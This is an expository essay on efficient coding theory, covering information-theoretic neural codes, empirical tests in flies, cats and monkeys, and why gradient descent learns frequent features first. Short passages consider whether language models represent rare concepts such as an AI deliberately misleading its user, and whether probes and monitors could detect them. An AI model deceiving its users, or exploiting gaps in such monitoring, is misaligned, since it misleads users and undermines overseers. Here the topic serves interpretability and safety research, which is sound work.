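# Efficient coding and how training data frequency shapes what neural networks represent

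## What efficient coding is, and the terms needed to apply it to neural networks

Efficient coding is the theory in neuroscience that a sensory system with limited resources should match its code to the statistics of its surroundings, and so devote those resources mainly to common inputs. The psychologist Fred Attneave and the physiologist Horace Barlow developed the idea in the 1950s, and researchers have since tested it on the visual systems of flies, cats and monkeys.

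Artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's language models, also have finite resources and take their structure from the statistics of their training data. They may therefore represent common things well and rare things badly. This possibility especially interests AI safety researchers because some of what they most want to find inside a model, such as deception or knowledge of how to build a weapon, may be rare in the data.

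### Redundancy and information

The theory starts from Claude Shannon's mathematical work on communication in the late 1940s. Shannon measured the information in a message by how improbable the message is, so a message with probability P carries −log₂ P bits. In written English, about one letter in ten is an E and about one in a thousand is a Z, so an E carries about 3.3 bits and a Z about 10 (Atick, 1992, *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?*). The average over all messages, H = −Σ P log₂ P, is the entropy of the source. The capacity C of a noiseless channel is the most information it can carry, which it reaches only if every symbol is equally frequent and no symbol helps to predict another. Redundancy is the unused fraction of capacity, 1 − H/C.

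With 26 letters and a blank, English has a capacity C of 4.76 bits per letter. Some letters are used more than others, which lowers the entropy to 4.03 bits. Shannon also accounted for how letters predict their neighbours and estimated the entropy at about 1.4 bits, which makes written English around 70 per cent redundant.

Attneave (1954), in *Some Informational Aspects of Visual Perception*, made the same point about what people see. He divided a simple picture, a black ink bottle on a brown desk against a white wall, into 4,000 cells and had people guess the colour of each cell in turn until they were right. Blind guessing among the three colours would produce about 4,000 errors. Six people made between 13 and 26 errors, mostly where a colour changed or an edge turned a corner. Attneave estimated that the picture held between 34 and 156 bits, out of a possible 6,340. The picture was contrived,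 but Atick cites studies of television signals that also put the redundancy of natural images above 90 per cent. Attneave concluded that a major function of perception is to describe the scene more economically than the receptors do.

Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, applied this to nerve cells by hypothesising that the relays along a sensory pathway recode messages to reduce redundancy while losing little information. His smallest example has two fibres entering a relay and two leaving it, each of which either fires or stays silent in a given instant. The four possible inputs can be paired with the four possible outputs in 24 ways, all of which preserve all the information but differ in how many impulses they use on average. Under Barlow's rule, the most common input produces no impulses and the rarest makes both output fibres fire.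 If the four inputs occur 90, 6, 3 and 1 per cent of the time, the rule uses an average of 0.11 impulses per instant, compared with 1.89 for the reverse assignment.

A code chosen this way is also a crude record of the environment, since the frequencies of past inputs determine it. Barlow pointed out that the code shows which input has been rarest, but not whether that input has occurred a few times or never.

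### A fly's neuron matched to its surroundings

The classic test of the theory is Laughlin's (1981) *A Simple Coding Procedure Enhances a Neuron's Information Capacity*, a study of the large monopolar cells just behind the light receptors in the blowfly's compound eye. Six receptors that carry the same signal converge on each cell, as the lecture slides *Source coding, channel capacity and neuronal systems* describe. The cell responds with a graded change of voltage instead of all-or-none impulses. It signals contrast, which is the brightness at a point minus the average brightness around it, divided by that average. A contrast of −1 is complete darkness, 0 is average brightness, and +1 is twice the average.

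The cell has only a few distinguishable response levels to cover this whole range. If it is too sensitive, its response reaches the maximum at moderate contrasts and is the same for everything brighter. If it is too insensitive, most natural contrasts fall into a few levels in the middle. According to information theory, the best compromise for a noiseless cell is to use every level equally often. The cell does this if its response follows the cumulative distribution of contrasts, so that the response to a given contrast, as a fraction of the maximum, equals the share of natural contrasts below it.

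The table applies this to a cell with 20 levels. The shares are made up, not Laughlin's measurements, and for simplicity the example assumes that contrasts are spread evenly within each row.

| Contrast | Share of inputs | Cumulative share | Levels, cumulative curve | Inputs per level | Levels, even spacing | Inputs per level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 to −0.6 | 5% | 5% | 1 | 5% | 4 | 1.25% |
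| −0.6 to −0.2 | 15% | 20% | 3 | 5% | 4 | 3.75% |
| −0.2 to +0.2 | 60% | 80% | 12 | 5% | 4 | 15% |
| +0.2 to +0.6 | 15% | 95% | 3 | 5% | 4 | 3.75% |
| +0.6 to +1.0 | 5% | 100% | 1 | 5% | 4 | 1.25% |

With the cumulative curve, each level handles 5 per cent of inputs, so a response carries log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits, compared with 3.70 bits for evenly spaced levels. However, a single level spans a contrast of about 0.03 near average brightness and 0.4 at either extreme, so contrasts of +0.65 and +0.95 produce the same response. The cell's response still distinguishes very bright spots from everything else, but not from one another.

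P(c) is the prior, the probability distribution of contrast in the environment, and o is the cell's response. If the cell uses its response levels equally often, the distribution of o is flat. Since P(o) do = P(c) dc, the response must then be o(c) = o_max ∫ P(c′) dc′, integrated from −1 to c. The slope of this curve is the cell's sensitivity, meaning how much the representation changes when the input changes slightly. The slope is proportional to P(c), so sensitivity is highest at the most common contrast and falls towards zero as contrasts become improbable.

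Laughlin measured the prior from horizontal scans of dry woodland and lakeside vegetation. He then recorded the cells' responses to sudden increases and decreases in light from a steady background. The averaged responses lie close to the predicted curve. This is good evidence that the prediction holds for one kind of cell and one input variable, in light bright enough for noise to matter little. It doesn't show how the match came about.

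A neuron can quickly match its response curve to a new distribution of inputs. *Efficient representation as a design principle for neural coding and computation* (Bialek, de Ruyter van Steveninck and Tishby, 2007) reviews experiments on another fly neuron, H1, which responds to horizontal motion. When experimenters changed the range of velocities, H1's response curve rescaled by about the factor that maximises the information it transmits. It rescaled almost as fast as possible, given how many samples it takes to detect that the distribution has changed. *Context dependent adaptation in a neural computation* (2025) treats this responsiveness to the distribution of inputs as the key insight of Barlow's hypothesis.

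Barlow's relay and Laughlin's fly cell seem to treat rare inputs in opposite ways. The relay gives a rare input more impulses, which makes it stand out, while the fly cell gives rare inputs fewer response levels, which makes them harder to tell apart. They differ because a different resource is limited in each. The relay has to keep its total number of impulses low, and using many for a rare input adds little to that total. The fly cell has a fixed number of response levels, so each level it uses for a rare contrast leaves one fewer for the common ones. "Efficient coding favours common inputs" is therefore not a complete prediction until we specify which resource is limited.

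### Where frequency is not enough

Barlow later thought that he and Attneave had overemphasized compression. In *Redundancy reduction revisited*, Barlow (2001) noted that the two human optic nerves contain about two million fibres, while the primary visual cortex has perhaps a billion neurons. Capacity therefore seems to grow along the pathway, and if so, redundancy must grow too. He also argued that a tightly compressed code, in which many neurons fire for many different inputs, makes it hard to count how often any one input has occurred, which an animal must do to learn. He still held that a brain must discover and exploit the statistics of its inputs.

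Bialek and colleagues raise a different difficulty. Shannon's measure does not depend on what a message means, so a theory built on it treats all bits as equally valuable, whereas some bits matter more to an animal than others. Barlow's 1961 paper had already discussed a rival hypothesis, that sensory relays detect "passwords", the particular stimuli that call for a particular response. He pointed to cells in the frog's retina that respond vigorously to the small moving objects a frog snaps at. An animal can therefore have excellent machinery for detecting something uncommon, provided that missing it is harmful enough. For an artificial network, the training penalty for an error corresponds to this harm.

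### Activations, features, directions and probes

An artificial neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The results are called activations. A representation is the pattern of internal activity that an input produces in a network. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every layer computes a list of numbers, often several thousand long, for each token. This list is the model's representation of the token in its context.

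A feature is a property of the input that this activity encodes, such as the angle of an edge in an image or the presence of toxic language in a sentence. Researchers often find that a feature's strength varies along a direction, a line in the space of activations. They calculate this strength by multiplying each activation by the direction's matching coordinate and adding the results. For example, in a toy network with two dimensions, a feature might have the direction (0.6, 0.8). Activations of (3, 1) give 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6, so the feature is strongly present, while activations of (1, −2) give −1.0. Networks can encode more features than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition.

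The network learns these directions through training by gradient descent. A program measures the network's error on some examples as a single number, the loss. It then computes how a small change in each weight would change the loss, adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss, and repeats the process many times. In pretraining, the longest stage for most language models, the task is to predict the next token in a vast collection of text. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This is again Shannon's measure of information, applied here to the model's predictions.

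Training minimises the average loss, so how much a model gains by learning a concept depends on how often the concept matters. If a concept matters for one prediction in a million, and learning it saves two bits on each such prediction, the average loss falls by two millionths of a bit. In post-training, which comes next and uses far less data, developers train the model further on chosen examples and on ratings of its answers, usually to make it a helpful and safe assistant. This stage can change what is common in the training data. For example, post-training data contains many polite refusals of dangerous requests, which are rare in ordinary web text.

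To learn what a network represents, researchers often use a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a concept from activations. To build a probe for toxic language, for example, they record the network's activations on texts with and without it, fit a direction and a threshold that separate the two groups, and test the result on new texts. A probe that works shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. A probe that fails is harder to interpret, because the problem may be its training examples. Researchers can also look for features without labelled examples by using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large dictionary of parts.

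### The long tail of words and concepts

Word frequencies in natural text are extremely uneven. They approximately follow Zipf's law, named after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, under which a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the most common one. If a text of one billion words with a vocabulary of 50,000 followed the law exactly, the most common word would appear about 88 million times, the thousandth about 88,000 times and the last about 1,750 times. The 100 most common words would make up 46 per cent of the text, and the rarer half of the vocabulary would make up 6 per cent.

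Concept frequencies also have long tails, though not always with this exact shape. A rare concept or word can be one that makes up a small share of the data or one that appears only a few times. In a text of ten trillion words, the last word of the idealised language would still have a share of under two in a million, but it would appear about 17 million times. If networks have difficulty with rare things because those things compete for limited space, the share should matter most. If the difficulty comes from having too few examples to learn from, the count should matter most, and larger training sets should help.

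### Whether, how faithfully, and for whom

A claim that a model "does not represent" a rare concept can mean several things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another. In the most basic sense, a network represents a concept if its activations differ systematically between inputs that involve the concept and inputs that do not. It represents the concept faithfully if it also distinguishes the concept's cases accurately, with little interference from other features. The blowfly's cell represents very bright spots, but not faithfully, because it merges them. A concept is detectable with a given tool if someone using that tool can find it in the activations and recognise it in new cases. Detectability therefore depends on the observer's tool and examples as well as on the network.

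Deception shows how these can differ. A language model has plenty of data from which to learn to represent lying, because text about people lying to one another is abundant, but text in which an AI system deliberately misleads its own user is much scarcer. A model might encode this rarer kind of deception with the same direction it uses for fiction or for honest mistakes, in which case the representation would exist but would not be faithful. Or it might encode AI deception distinctly, but in a way that a probe trained on obvious lies from stories misses.

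Rarity can cause problems at each of these points. Representing a concept that is rare in the training data reduces the loss only slightly, so the network may not represent it at all, or may give it a representation that overlaps heavily with others. Rarity also makes it harder for an observer to find the real examples needed to train and check a probe. For hazardous knowledge, developers may deliberately remove the relevant text from pretraining so that the network represents the subject badly. This conflicts with the needs of someone building a monitor to catch dangerous requests, who needs the network to represent the subject well enough to recognise them.

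## How an optimal code divides limited resources between common and rare inputs

A neuron that uses every response level equally often, as Laughlin's fly cell does, carries the most information but can make large errors on rare inputs. A code that keeps the average error small gives rare inputs more of the same response range, so errors on them are much smaller. How precisely an optimal code represents rare inputs therefore depends on what it optimises as well as on which resource is limited.

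### One variable on a scale of fixed length

Von der Twer and MacLeod (2001), in *Optimal nonlinear codes for the perception of natural colours*, worked out how best to divide the limited response range of a single noisy signal among its inputs. An input x produces a response y = f(x) + n, where f is a rising curve and n is random noise with the same standard deviation σ at every response. A disturbance of size n in the response is equivalent to a change of n/f′(x) in the input, so the typical error near x is σ/f′(x), and a steeper curve gives finer resolution. But the response has a fixed range L, and the slopes must add up to it: ∫ f′(x) dx = L. Making the curve steeper in one place therefore makes it flatter somewhere else.

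Suppose first that the code should minimise the average squared error, ∫ p(x) σ²/f′(x)² dx, where p is the prior. Adding slope at x lowers this error at the rate 2σ²p(x)/f′(x)³. At the optimum this rate is the same for every input, since otherwise moving slope from an input with a lower rate to one with a higher rate would reduce the error. Setting the rate equal to a constant gives f′(x) ∝ p(x)^(1/3), so resolution is proportional to the cube root of the prior.

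A code that maximises information instead should maximise the average of log f′(x), because with low noise the information in the response equals this average plus a constant. A small increase in slope at x raises the average in proportion to p(x)/f′(x). At the optimum this ratio is the same for every x, so f′(x) ∝ p(x), which is Laughlin's rule. For an input 1,000 times rarer than another, the information-maximising code is 1,000 times coarser, while the code that minimises squared error is only 10 times coarser.

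Suppose x ranges from 0 to 2, values below 1 are 1,000 times as common as values above 1, and values are spread evenly within each half. If the response range is 10,000 times the standard deviation of the noise, the code has 10,000 noise-sized steps to divide between the two halves.

| Rule for dividing the steps | Steps, common half | Steps, rare half | Average squared error (lowest = 1) | Information lost per input |
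|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5,000 | 5,000 | 3 | 0.99 bits |
| Proportional to p | 9,990 | 10 | 750 | 0 |
| Proportional to the cube root of p | 9,091 | 909 | 1 | 0.13 bits |

The cube-root rule takes 9 per cent of the steps away from the common half and gives the rare half 91 times as many as before. This reduces average information by only 0.13 bits out of about 11. Two codes can therefore carry almost the same average information and still differ nearly a hundredfold in how finely they resolve rare inputs.

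Von der Twer and MacLeod show that minimising the average nth power of the error makes the code's slope proportional to the (n + 1)th root of the prior. An input 1,000 times rarer gets a code about 32 times coarser if n is 1, 10 times coarser if n is 2 (squared error), and twice as coarse if n is 9. As n approaches zero, the size of an error stops mattering and the optimal code follows Laughlin's rule. The largest errors dominate the average as n grows, so the optimal code approaches equal resolution everywhere.

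### Fisher information and the population model

Brains usually encode a variable with many neurons, each of which responds to a limited range of values. Comparing codes of this kind requires a measure of precision that applies to any noisy response, and the usual choice is Fisher information. If p(r|s) is the probability of response r to stimulus s, the Fisher information at s is

J(s) = −E[∂² log p(r|s) / ∂s²],

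averaged over the responses that s produces. It is high where a small change in the stimulus greatly changes the probabilities of the responses. For the single signal above, it is simply f′(x)²/σ².

Each neuron in a population has a tuning curve h(s), its average spike count for each stimulus value. If the counts vary independently and follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean, each neuron contributes h′(s)²/h(s) to the total Fisher information. For example, a neuron that fires 25 spikes on average at some orientation, with that average changing by 5 spikes per degree, contributes 5²/25 = 1. A neuron contributes nothing at the peak of its curve, where it fires most, because the slope there is zero.

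By the Cramér–Rao inequality, the standard deviation of an unbiased estimate of s cannot be smaller than 1/√J(s). With a Fisher information of 1, this limit is one degree, and four such neurons would lower it to half a degree. The discrimination threshold, the smallest difference an observer can reliably detect, also has a lower limit proportional to 1/√J(s).

Ganguli and Simoncelli (2014), in *Efficient Sensory Encoding and Bayesian Inference with Heterogeneous Neural Populations*, used this measure to find the best population of N neurons that fires R spikes per second on average. They began with identical, evenly spaced, bell-shaped tuning curves, then varied the density d(s), which is the number of neurons per unit of the stimulus, and the gain g(s), which sets their peak firing rate. Where density rises, the curves also become narrower, so about the same number overlap at every point.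 Doubling the density doubles every slope and quadruples the Fisher information. Doubling the gain only doubles the Fisher information, because the noise grows too. The Fisher information is therefore J(s) ∝ d(s)²g(s).

Every neuron counts toward the total N, even if the stimuli it responds to never occur, so ∫ d(s) ds = N. The limit on spikes applies to an average weighted by how often each stimulus occurs, ∫ p(s) g(s) ds = R, so strong responses to a rare stimulus use up very little of it.

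The population that maximises information has density d(s) = Np(s) and the same gain everywhere. Each neuron then covers an equal share of the probability, much as each level of the fly cell's response does. Fisher information is proportional to p², and the lowest achievable threshold is proportional to 1/p.

Ganguli and Simoncelli (2012), in *Implicit embedding of prior probabilities in optimally efficient neural populations*, also considered minimising the average squared threshold. Its lower limit is Δ² ∫ p(s)/J(s) ds, where Δ is a constant set by the task. This is also the limit on squared error for an unbiased estimate. The optimal density of neurons is proportional to the square root of the prior, p^(1/2), and the optimal gain to p^(−1/2). Fisher information is then proportional to p^(1/2) and the threshold to p^(−1/4). For a stimulus 1,000 times rarer, the population has about 32 times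 fewer neurons per unit of the stimulus, each with a peak firing rate about 32 times higher, and the threshold is about 5.6 times higher.

Rare stimuli do somewhat better here than on the fixed scale, where minimising squared error made the code 10 times coarser. They do better because spikes that a neuron seldom has to fire add little to the total, an effect that Barlow's relay also used. If the gain had to be the same everywhere, the cube-root rule would apply again.

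Morais and Pillow (2018), in *Power-law efficient neural codes provide general link between perceptual bias and discriminability*, put many such results into one formula. Fisher information J(s) is proportional to p(s)^q, with q = 1/(α + β). The value of α depends on the code's aim and is 0 for maximising information and 1 for minimising squared error. The value of β depends on the resource limit, which holds ∫ J(s)^β ds below a fixed total. A scale of fixed length has β = 1/2, so q is 2 for maximising information and 2/3 for minimising squared error. But an information-maximising code with β = 2 has q = 1/2, the same exponent that Ganguli and Simoncelli derived for squared thresholds. We therefore cannot infer a system's aim from a measured exponent unless we know the resource limit independently.

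These models describe a single variable, whereas most neurons respond to several at once. In *Efficient sensory coding of multidimensional stimuli*, Yerxa, Kee and colleagues (2020) extended the information-maximising solution to any number of dimensions and found that density should still be proportional to probability. The shapes of individual tuning curves are harder to predict when the variables depend on one another.

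Another weakness is that Fisher information gives only limits on error and on transmitted information, and these limits can be loose when neurons are few or fire little. According to *MSE-based analysis of optimal tuning functions predicts phenomena observed in sensory neurons* (2010), predictions from such limits can even be the opposite of predictions from the true error. The approximation is least reliable where Fisher information is low, which in an information-maximising code is at the rare inputs.

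### How the predictions fared against measurements

Ganguli and Simoncelli (2016), in *Neural and perceptual signatures of efficient sensory coding*, compared the model with data on three visual and two auditory variables. They estimated the priors for orientation and spatial frequency (how fine a pattern is) from 816 photographs, and the priors for pitch and the rate at which loudness fluctuates from almost four hours of recordings of animals, background noise and a university campus. They took cell properties from published recordings in cats and monkeys, and discrimination thresholds from published experiments on people. The model does not fix the absolute values of N and R, so they rescaled each predicted curve to fit the data and tested only its shape.

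Human thresholds followed the predicted curves closely. For example, people distinguish horizontal and vertical lines more finely than oblique ones, and horizontal and vertical edges are more common in photographs. The prior for the speed of motion was too difficult to measure, so Ganguli and Simoncelli inferred it from human thresholds and used it to predict the cells' properties. Speed therefore provides no independent test of how thresholds depend on the environment.

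The table shows how well the model predicted tuning curve widths under each aim, and whether the distribution of cells differed detectably from the information-maximising prediction. The orientation recordings had no data on widths.

| Variable | Cells | Variance in width explained, maximising information | Variance in width explained, minimising squared threshold | Mismatch in cell density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
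| Sound frequency | 553 (cat) | 39.6% | 32.0% | p < 0.001 |
| Loudness fluctuation | 262 (cat) | 69.1% | 55.8% | p < 0.001 |
| Spatial frequency | 538 (monkey) | 47.7% | 36.0% | p < 0.001 |
| Speed | 76 (monkey) | 67.4% | 55.0% | p = 0.15 |

Much of the variance in width remains unexplained, but most of it seems to be scatter between individual cells. The information-maximising predictions explained between 93.5 and 98.8 per cent as much variance as a power law with two more adjustable parameters. The information-maximising version of the model also requires that gain not vary systematically with the preferred stimulus, and the measured gains showed no such relation.

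The evidence on cell density is weaker. The measured densities were closer to the predictions than to an even spread, but they clearly differed from the predictions for three of the four variables in the table. Biased sampling may partly explain this, because experimenters tend to find cells by presenting stimuli from the middle of the usual range. In another set of 2,598 orientation-tuned cells from cats, more cells preferred horizontal and vertical than other orientations, but the difference was much smaller than predicted. Those cells responded to many parts of the visual field, whereas the monkey cells that matched the prediction responded to areas near its centre.

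Adaptation experiments test whether precision shifts when recent input changes. In *Adaptation optimizes sensory encoding for future stimuli*, Mao, Rothkopf and Stocker (2025) showed five people a pattern with a single orientation for a minute, and again before each trial, and measured how finely they could tell orientations apart. Discrimination improved at the orientation they had been seeing, improved slightly at right angles to it, and worsened slightly in between. Total coding capacity, estimated from the square root of Fisher information, stayed nearly constant, as predicted if adaptation redistributes a fixed budget across orientations.

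The theory has also had some success outside the senses. *Reward prediction error neurons implement an efficient code for reward* (Schütt, Kim and Ma, 2024) applied it to 39 dopamine neurons in mice given rewards of seven sizes. These neurons respond more strongly to larger rewards, so their tuning curves rise steadily instead of peaking. A neuron that responds only to large rewards seldom fires, and the theory predicts that it will have a higher maximum rate. The recordings showed this pattern, with a correlation of 0.64 between a neuron's threshold and its gain. Neurons with higher thresholds also had shallower curves, as predicted for the thinly populated upper end of the distribution. But the curves in general were shallower than the theory allows, perhaps because the model leaves out noise in the neurons' inputs.

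Colour vision gives more support to minimising squared error. Natural colours cluster around white, and von der Twer and MacLeod compared their distribution with the responses of two classes of cell in the primate visual pathway. Parvocellular cells, which carry colour, covered a range that roughly matched the cube-root rule. Magnocellular cells reached their maximum response much too early to fit the rule. Von der Twer and MacLeod took this as evidence that these cells mainly detect boundaries. One exponent seems unlikely to hold for all neurons, even within a single sense.

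### When rare inputs get nothing

Under the power laws above, the code represents rarer inputs more coarsely, but every input with a positive probability keeps some resolution. An optimal code gives some quantities zero bits when it has several separate quantities to describe and too few bits for all of them. Reverse water-filling, a procedure from rate-distortion theory (the part of information theory that deals with approximate descriptions), gives the best allocation.

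In the standard case, a code divides a limited number of bits among several independent, normally distributed components to minimise the sum of their squared errors. If a component has variance σ² and gets R bits, its lowest possible error is σ² × 2^(−2R), so each additional bit cuts the error to a quarter of its previous value. If the component gets no bits, the best guess is its average, and the error equals its variance.

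If a code has 3 bits to divide among four components with variances of 16, 4, 1 and 0.25, the first bit reduces error most on the first component, from 16 to 4. The first two components then have equal errors of 4, and giving each one of the remaining bits lowers both errors to 1. The components have received 2, 1, 0 and 0 bits, and the total error is 3.25. Dividing the bits equally would have left a total error of about 7.5, because half of them would have gone to the last two components, which contribute little error even with no bits.

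With 6 bits, the three extra bits go to the first three components, which each had an error of 1. The allocation becomes 3, 2, 1 and 0 bits, and every error is now 0.25. The fourth component still gets no bits, but it is now at the cutoff, so any further capacity would be divided equally among all four.

In general, the optimal allocation depends on a threshold θ, called the "water level", which falls as the bit budget grows. A component with variance σ² above θ gets ½ log₂(σ²/θ) bits, just enough to reduce its error to θ, and components with variance below θ get none. In the example, θ is 1 with a budget of 3 bits and 0.25 with a budget of 6.

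Rarity lowers a feature's variance. Suppose a feature has strength a in a small share p of inputs and is absent from the rest. Its variance is a²p(1 − p), or roughly a²p. A feature 64 times rarer than another of the same strength therefore has about one sixty-fourth of the variance, the same ratio as between the fourth component and the first. It would need to be eight times as strong to match the other feature's variance. If its variance falls below the cutoff, the best reconstruction always uses the feature's average value, which is close to zero, even when the feature is present.

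The formula assumes normally distributed components, and it overstates how much an optimal code neglects rare features that are either present or absent. The presence or absence of a feature that occurs once in 1,000 inputs carries only about 0.011 bits of information per input on average. A code that uses extra bits only when the feature appears can therefore record it using little capacity. The formula's sharp cutoff better describes codes that must reserve part of their capacity for a feature all the time.

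### When rare inputs are costly

All these allocations treat an error of a given size as equally bad wherever it occurs. The main objection to applying them to animals, or to anything else with a purpose, is that how often an input occurs doesn't determine how much it matters. A rabbit may see thousands of harmless shadows for every hawk, but mistaking a hawk for a shadow could kill it. Barlow's "password" hypothesis started from the same concern.

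Defenders of efficient coding can answer by weighting errors in the objective by how much they matter. If c(x) is the weight on a squared error at x, the quantity to minimise on the fixed scale becomes ∫ p(x)c(x)σ²/f′(x)² dx. The best slope is then proportional to the cube root of p(x)c(x), so an input that is 1,000 times rarer than another gets the same resolution if its errors have 1,000 times the weight.

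The same change can keep components that reverse water-filling would otherwise drop. If errors in the fourth component are weighted 64 times as heavily as errors in the others, its weighted variance rises from 0.25 to 16. With 3 bits, the first and fourth components now get 1⅓ bits each, the second gets a third of a bit, and the third gets none.

This answer preserves the mathematics but makes the theory harder to test. Almost any allocation is optimal for some set of costs, so inferring the costs from the allocation does not explain the allocation. Researchers have to measure the costs independently or set them in an experiment.

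In *Efficient sampling and noisy decisions*, Heng, Woodford and Polania (2020) tested seven people under two reward schemes. In about 2,400 trials each, participants saw two clouds of dots and chose the one with more dots. Large numbers of dots were rarer than small ones. In one condition, participants earned money for each correct answer. In the other, they earned more the more dots their chosen cloud contained, so a mistake lost them more money when the two numbers were further apart. For the kind of code that Heng and colleagues studied, the discrimination threshold for a number that appears with frequency p should be proportional to 1/p in the first condition and to p^(−2/3) in the second. If one number is 1,000 times rarer than another, its threshold should therefore be 1,000 times larger in the first condition but only 100 times larger in the second. The second reward scheme should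 thus shift precision towards the larger, rarer numbers.

The participants' choices fitted neither optimum. Decision by sampling, a model in which the brain compares each number with a few remembered examples, best fitted six of the seven people in the first condition and all seven in the second. Such a code depends on how often numbers have occurred, whatever the reward. Heng and colleagues argue that it is efficient in another way, because it requires little knowledge of the prior and loses little accuracy. The experiment shows that a system may not favour rare inputs even when it has a reason to, but with only seven participants and one kind of task, it cannot show that codes generally ignore the consequences of errors.

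The objective can also be to encode the worst-encoded input as well as possible, regardless of how often it occurs. Paris, Hubert and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-selective retinal ganglion cells encode motion direction uniformly*, found signs of this in the rabbit retina. The cells they studied respond to moving objects and come in four types, whose preferred directions cluster around the four cardinal directions, so no type is centred on a diagonal. Paris and colleagues analysed recordings of 82 cells responding to a bar of light that moved in 36 directions, and formed 648 groups with one cell of each type. In 67.7 per cent of the groups, the information about the worst-encoded direction was more than 80 per cent of the average. The tuning curves are broad, about 100 degrees wide at half their height, so two or more cells respond to diagonal motion at intermediate rates and together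 make up for the lack of a diagonal type.

Paris and colleagues then varied the widths of the curves in simulation. Narrower curves would have raised the average information. The real groups of cells fell short of the best possible average by a median of 0.433 bits, but of the best possible minimum by only 0.184 bits. In a second set of recordings with slower motion, the two shortfalls were closer, at about 0.5 and 0.35 bits. They conclude that the cells avoid blind spots at the expense of average information, but suggest this is only one influence among others, since even the minimum was rarely at its highest possible value.

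The even sensitivity is consistent with allocation by frequency, because the calculations assume that all directions of motion are equally common, and in that case every rule in this section also favours equal precision. The width of the curves, however, is evidence against the information-maximising version. No one has tested whether these cells would encode a direction less precisely if it were rare. A code that minimises its worst-case error would keep resolution equal whatever the prior, as von der Twer and MacLeod's family of codes does when n becomes very large.

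## Why gradient descent learns frequent features first, even without a resource limit

The allocation rules in the previous section all assume that something is scarce, such as response levels, spikes or bits. Large artificial networks often have spare capacity. Their layers can contain more units than an image has pixels, they usually add no noise to their activations after training, and they can memorise millions of examples of random noise. In *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that such networks are still most sensitive to common inputs. They attributed this to gradient descent, which makes a network respond to common features first. If training stops before the network has fully learned the rare features, it remains less sensitive to them.

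### Orientation and hue in vision networks

Benjamin and colleagues studied three networks trained to recognise objects in ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Two of them, VGG16 and ResNet18, are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. The third, a vision transformer, cuts the image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens.

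They showed each network striped patterns at different angles and calculated how much each layer's activations changed when the angle changed slightly. For a layer with activations y₁ to y_N, the sensitivity to an angle θ is

D(θ) = Σ (∂yᵢ/∂θ)².

If a layer had two units whose activations changed by 3 and 4 per degree, its sensitivity would be 9 + 16 = 25. This equals the Fisher information the layer would have if each activation had independent Gaussian noise with a variance of 1, so it can be compared with estimates from human discrimination thresholds.

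All three networks were most sensitive near horizontal and vertical, the most common orientations in photographs, and the pattern was stronger in deeper layers. Networks with random initial weights did not have it, and shuffling the weights of a trained network destroyed it. Benjamin and colleagues then retrained some of the networks, though not the transformer, on images rotated by 45 degrees. Sensitivity fell at horizontal and vertical and rose at the diagonals.

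However, the pattern did not rotate by the full 45 degrees. The retrained networks kept some of their extra sensitivity to horizontal and vertical orientations, and Benjamin and colleagues traced part of the orientation effect to architecture. Some convolutional networks pool activations, combining those from neighbouring positions. Pooling over overlapping regions on a rectangular grid is enough to make a network more sensitive to these orientations.

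Hue is a cleaner test, because a rectangular grid should not favour any colour. ResNet18 was more sensitive to hues that were more common among the strongly coloured pixels in ImageNet. When Benjamin and colleagues shifted every hue by 90 degrees around the colour wheel and retrained the network, its sensitivity shifted to match. They show each result for a single network, so we can't tell how much the pattern varies between training runs.

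An independent experiment with repeated runs supports the orientation result. Henderson and Serences (2021), in *Biased orientation representations can be explained by experience*, trained 12 copies of VGG16, four on upright images, four on images rotated by 22.5 degrees and four on images rotated by 45 degrees. They also masked the images with a soft-edged circle to remove the straight borders. The networks in each group were best at distinguishing orientations close to those most common in their training images. Untrained networks had a weak bias toward horizontal and vertical in their later layers, but a standard trained network's bias was more than five times as large at the deepest layer.

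Training produced a code that favours common orientations, but it only approximately matched the optimal code in efficient coding theory. In an information-maximising code, Fisher information would peak exactly at horizontal and vertical. In the standard trained network, it peaked about 5 degrees to either side and dipped in between. Many units had narrow tuning curves centred exactly on horizontal or vertical, and a unit adds no Fisher information at the centre of its tuning curve.

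### Why a feature's variance sets its learning speed

Benjamin and colleagues explained the effect with a network simple enough that its learning can be solved exactly. The network is a single matrix W, trained to reproduce its input x as Wx. The identity matrix copies every feature perfectly, and the network is large enough to learn it.

Suppose that the input's features vary independently, that feature i has variance λᵢ, and that the network reproduces a fraction wᵢ of the feature's variation, starting from zero. The missing fraction is 1 − wᵢ, so the feature adds ½λᵢ(1 − wᵢ)² to the average loss. (The factor of ½ is a convention that simplifies the next step.) Gradient descent changes wᵢ in proportion to the slope of this loss:

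dwᵢ/dt = λᵢ(1 − wᵢ), and therefore 1 − wᵢ = e^(−λᵢt).

Here t is the number of training steps times the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Each feature's error shrinks exponentially, at a rate equal to the feature's variance. If features are correlated, the same equation applies to the principal components of the data, the uncorrelated directions along which the inputs vary.

Benjamin and colleagues call λ a standard deviation, but they define it as an eigenvalue of the inputs' covariance matrix, which is a variance. They build on the mathematics of *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013), which describes the same quantities as variances. The distinction matters for rare features because a feature present in a small share p of inputs has a variance of p(1 − p), which is close to p, but a standard deviation close to √p, which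 is much larger.

A feature present in 1 of 10 inputs has a variance of 0.09, and one present in 1 of 10,000 has a variance of about 0.0001. The network learns each feature at a rate proportional to its variance, so it learns the common one about 900 times faster. When the error on the common feature has fallen below 1 per cent of its initial value, the error on the rare one is still above 99 per cent. If the rate were proportional to standard deviation instead, the network would learn the common feature only 30 times faster, and about 86 per cent of the rare feature's error would remain at that point.

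A higher learning rate cannot close the gap between the common and rare features. Each step multiplies a feature's error by 1 minus the product of the learning rate and the feature's variance. If the learning rate were above about 22, each step would overshoot so far that the common feature's error would grow. At that limit, each step removes only about 0.2 per cent of the rare feature's error.

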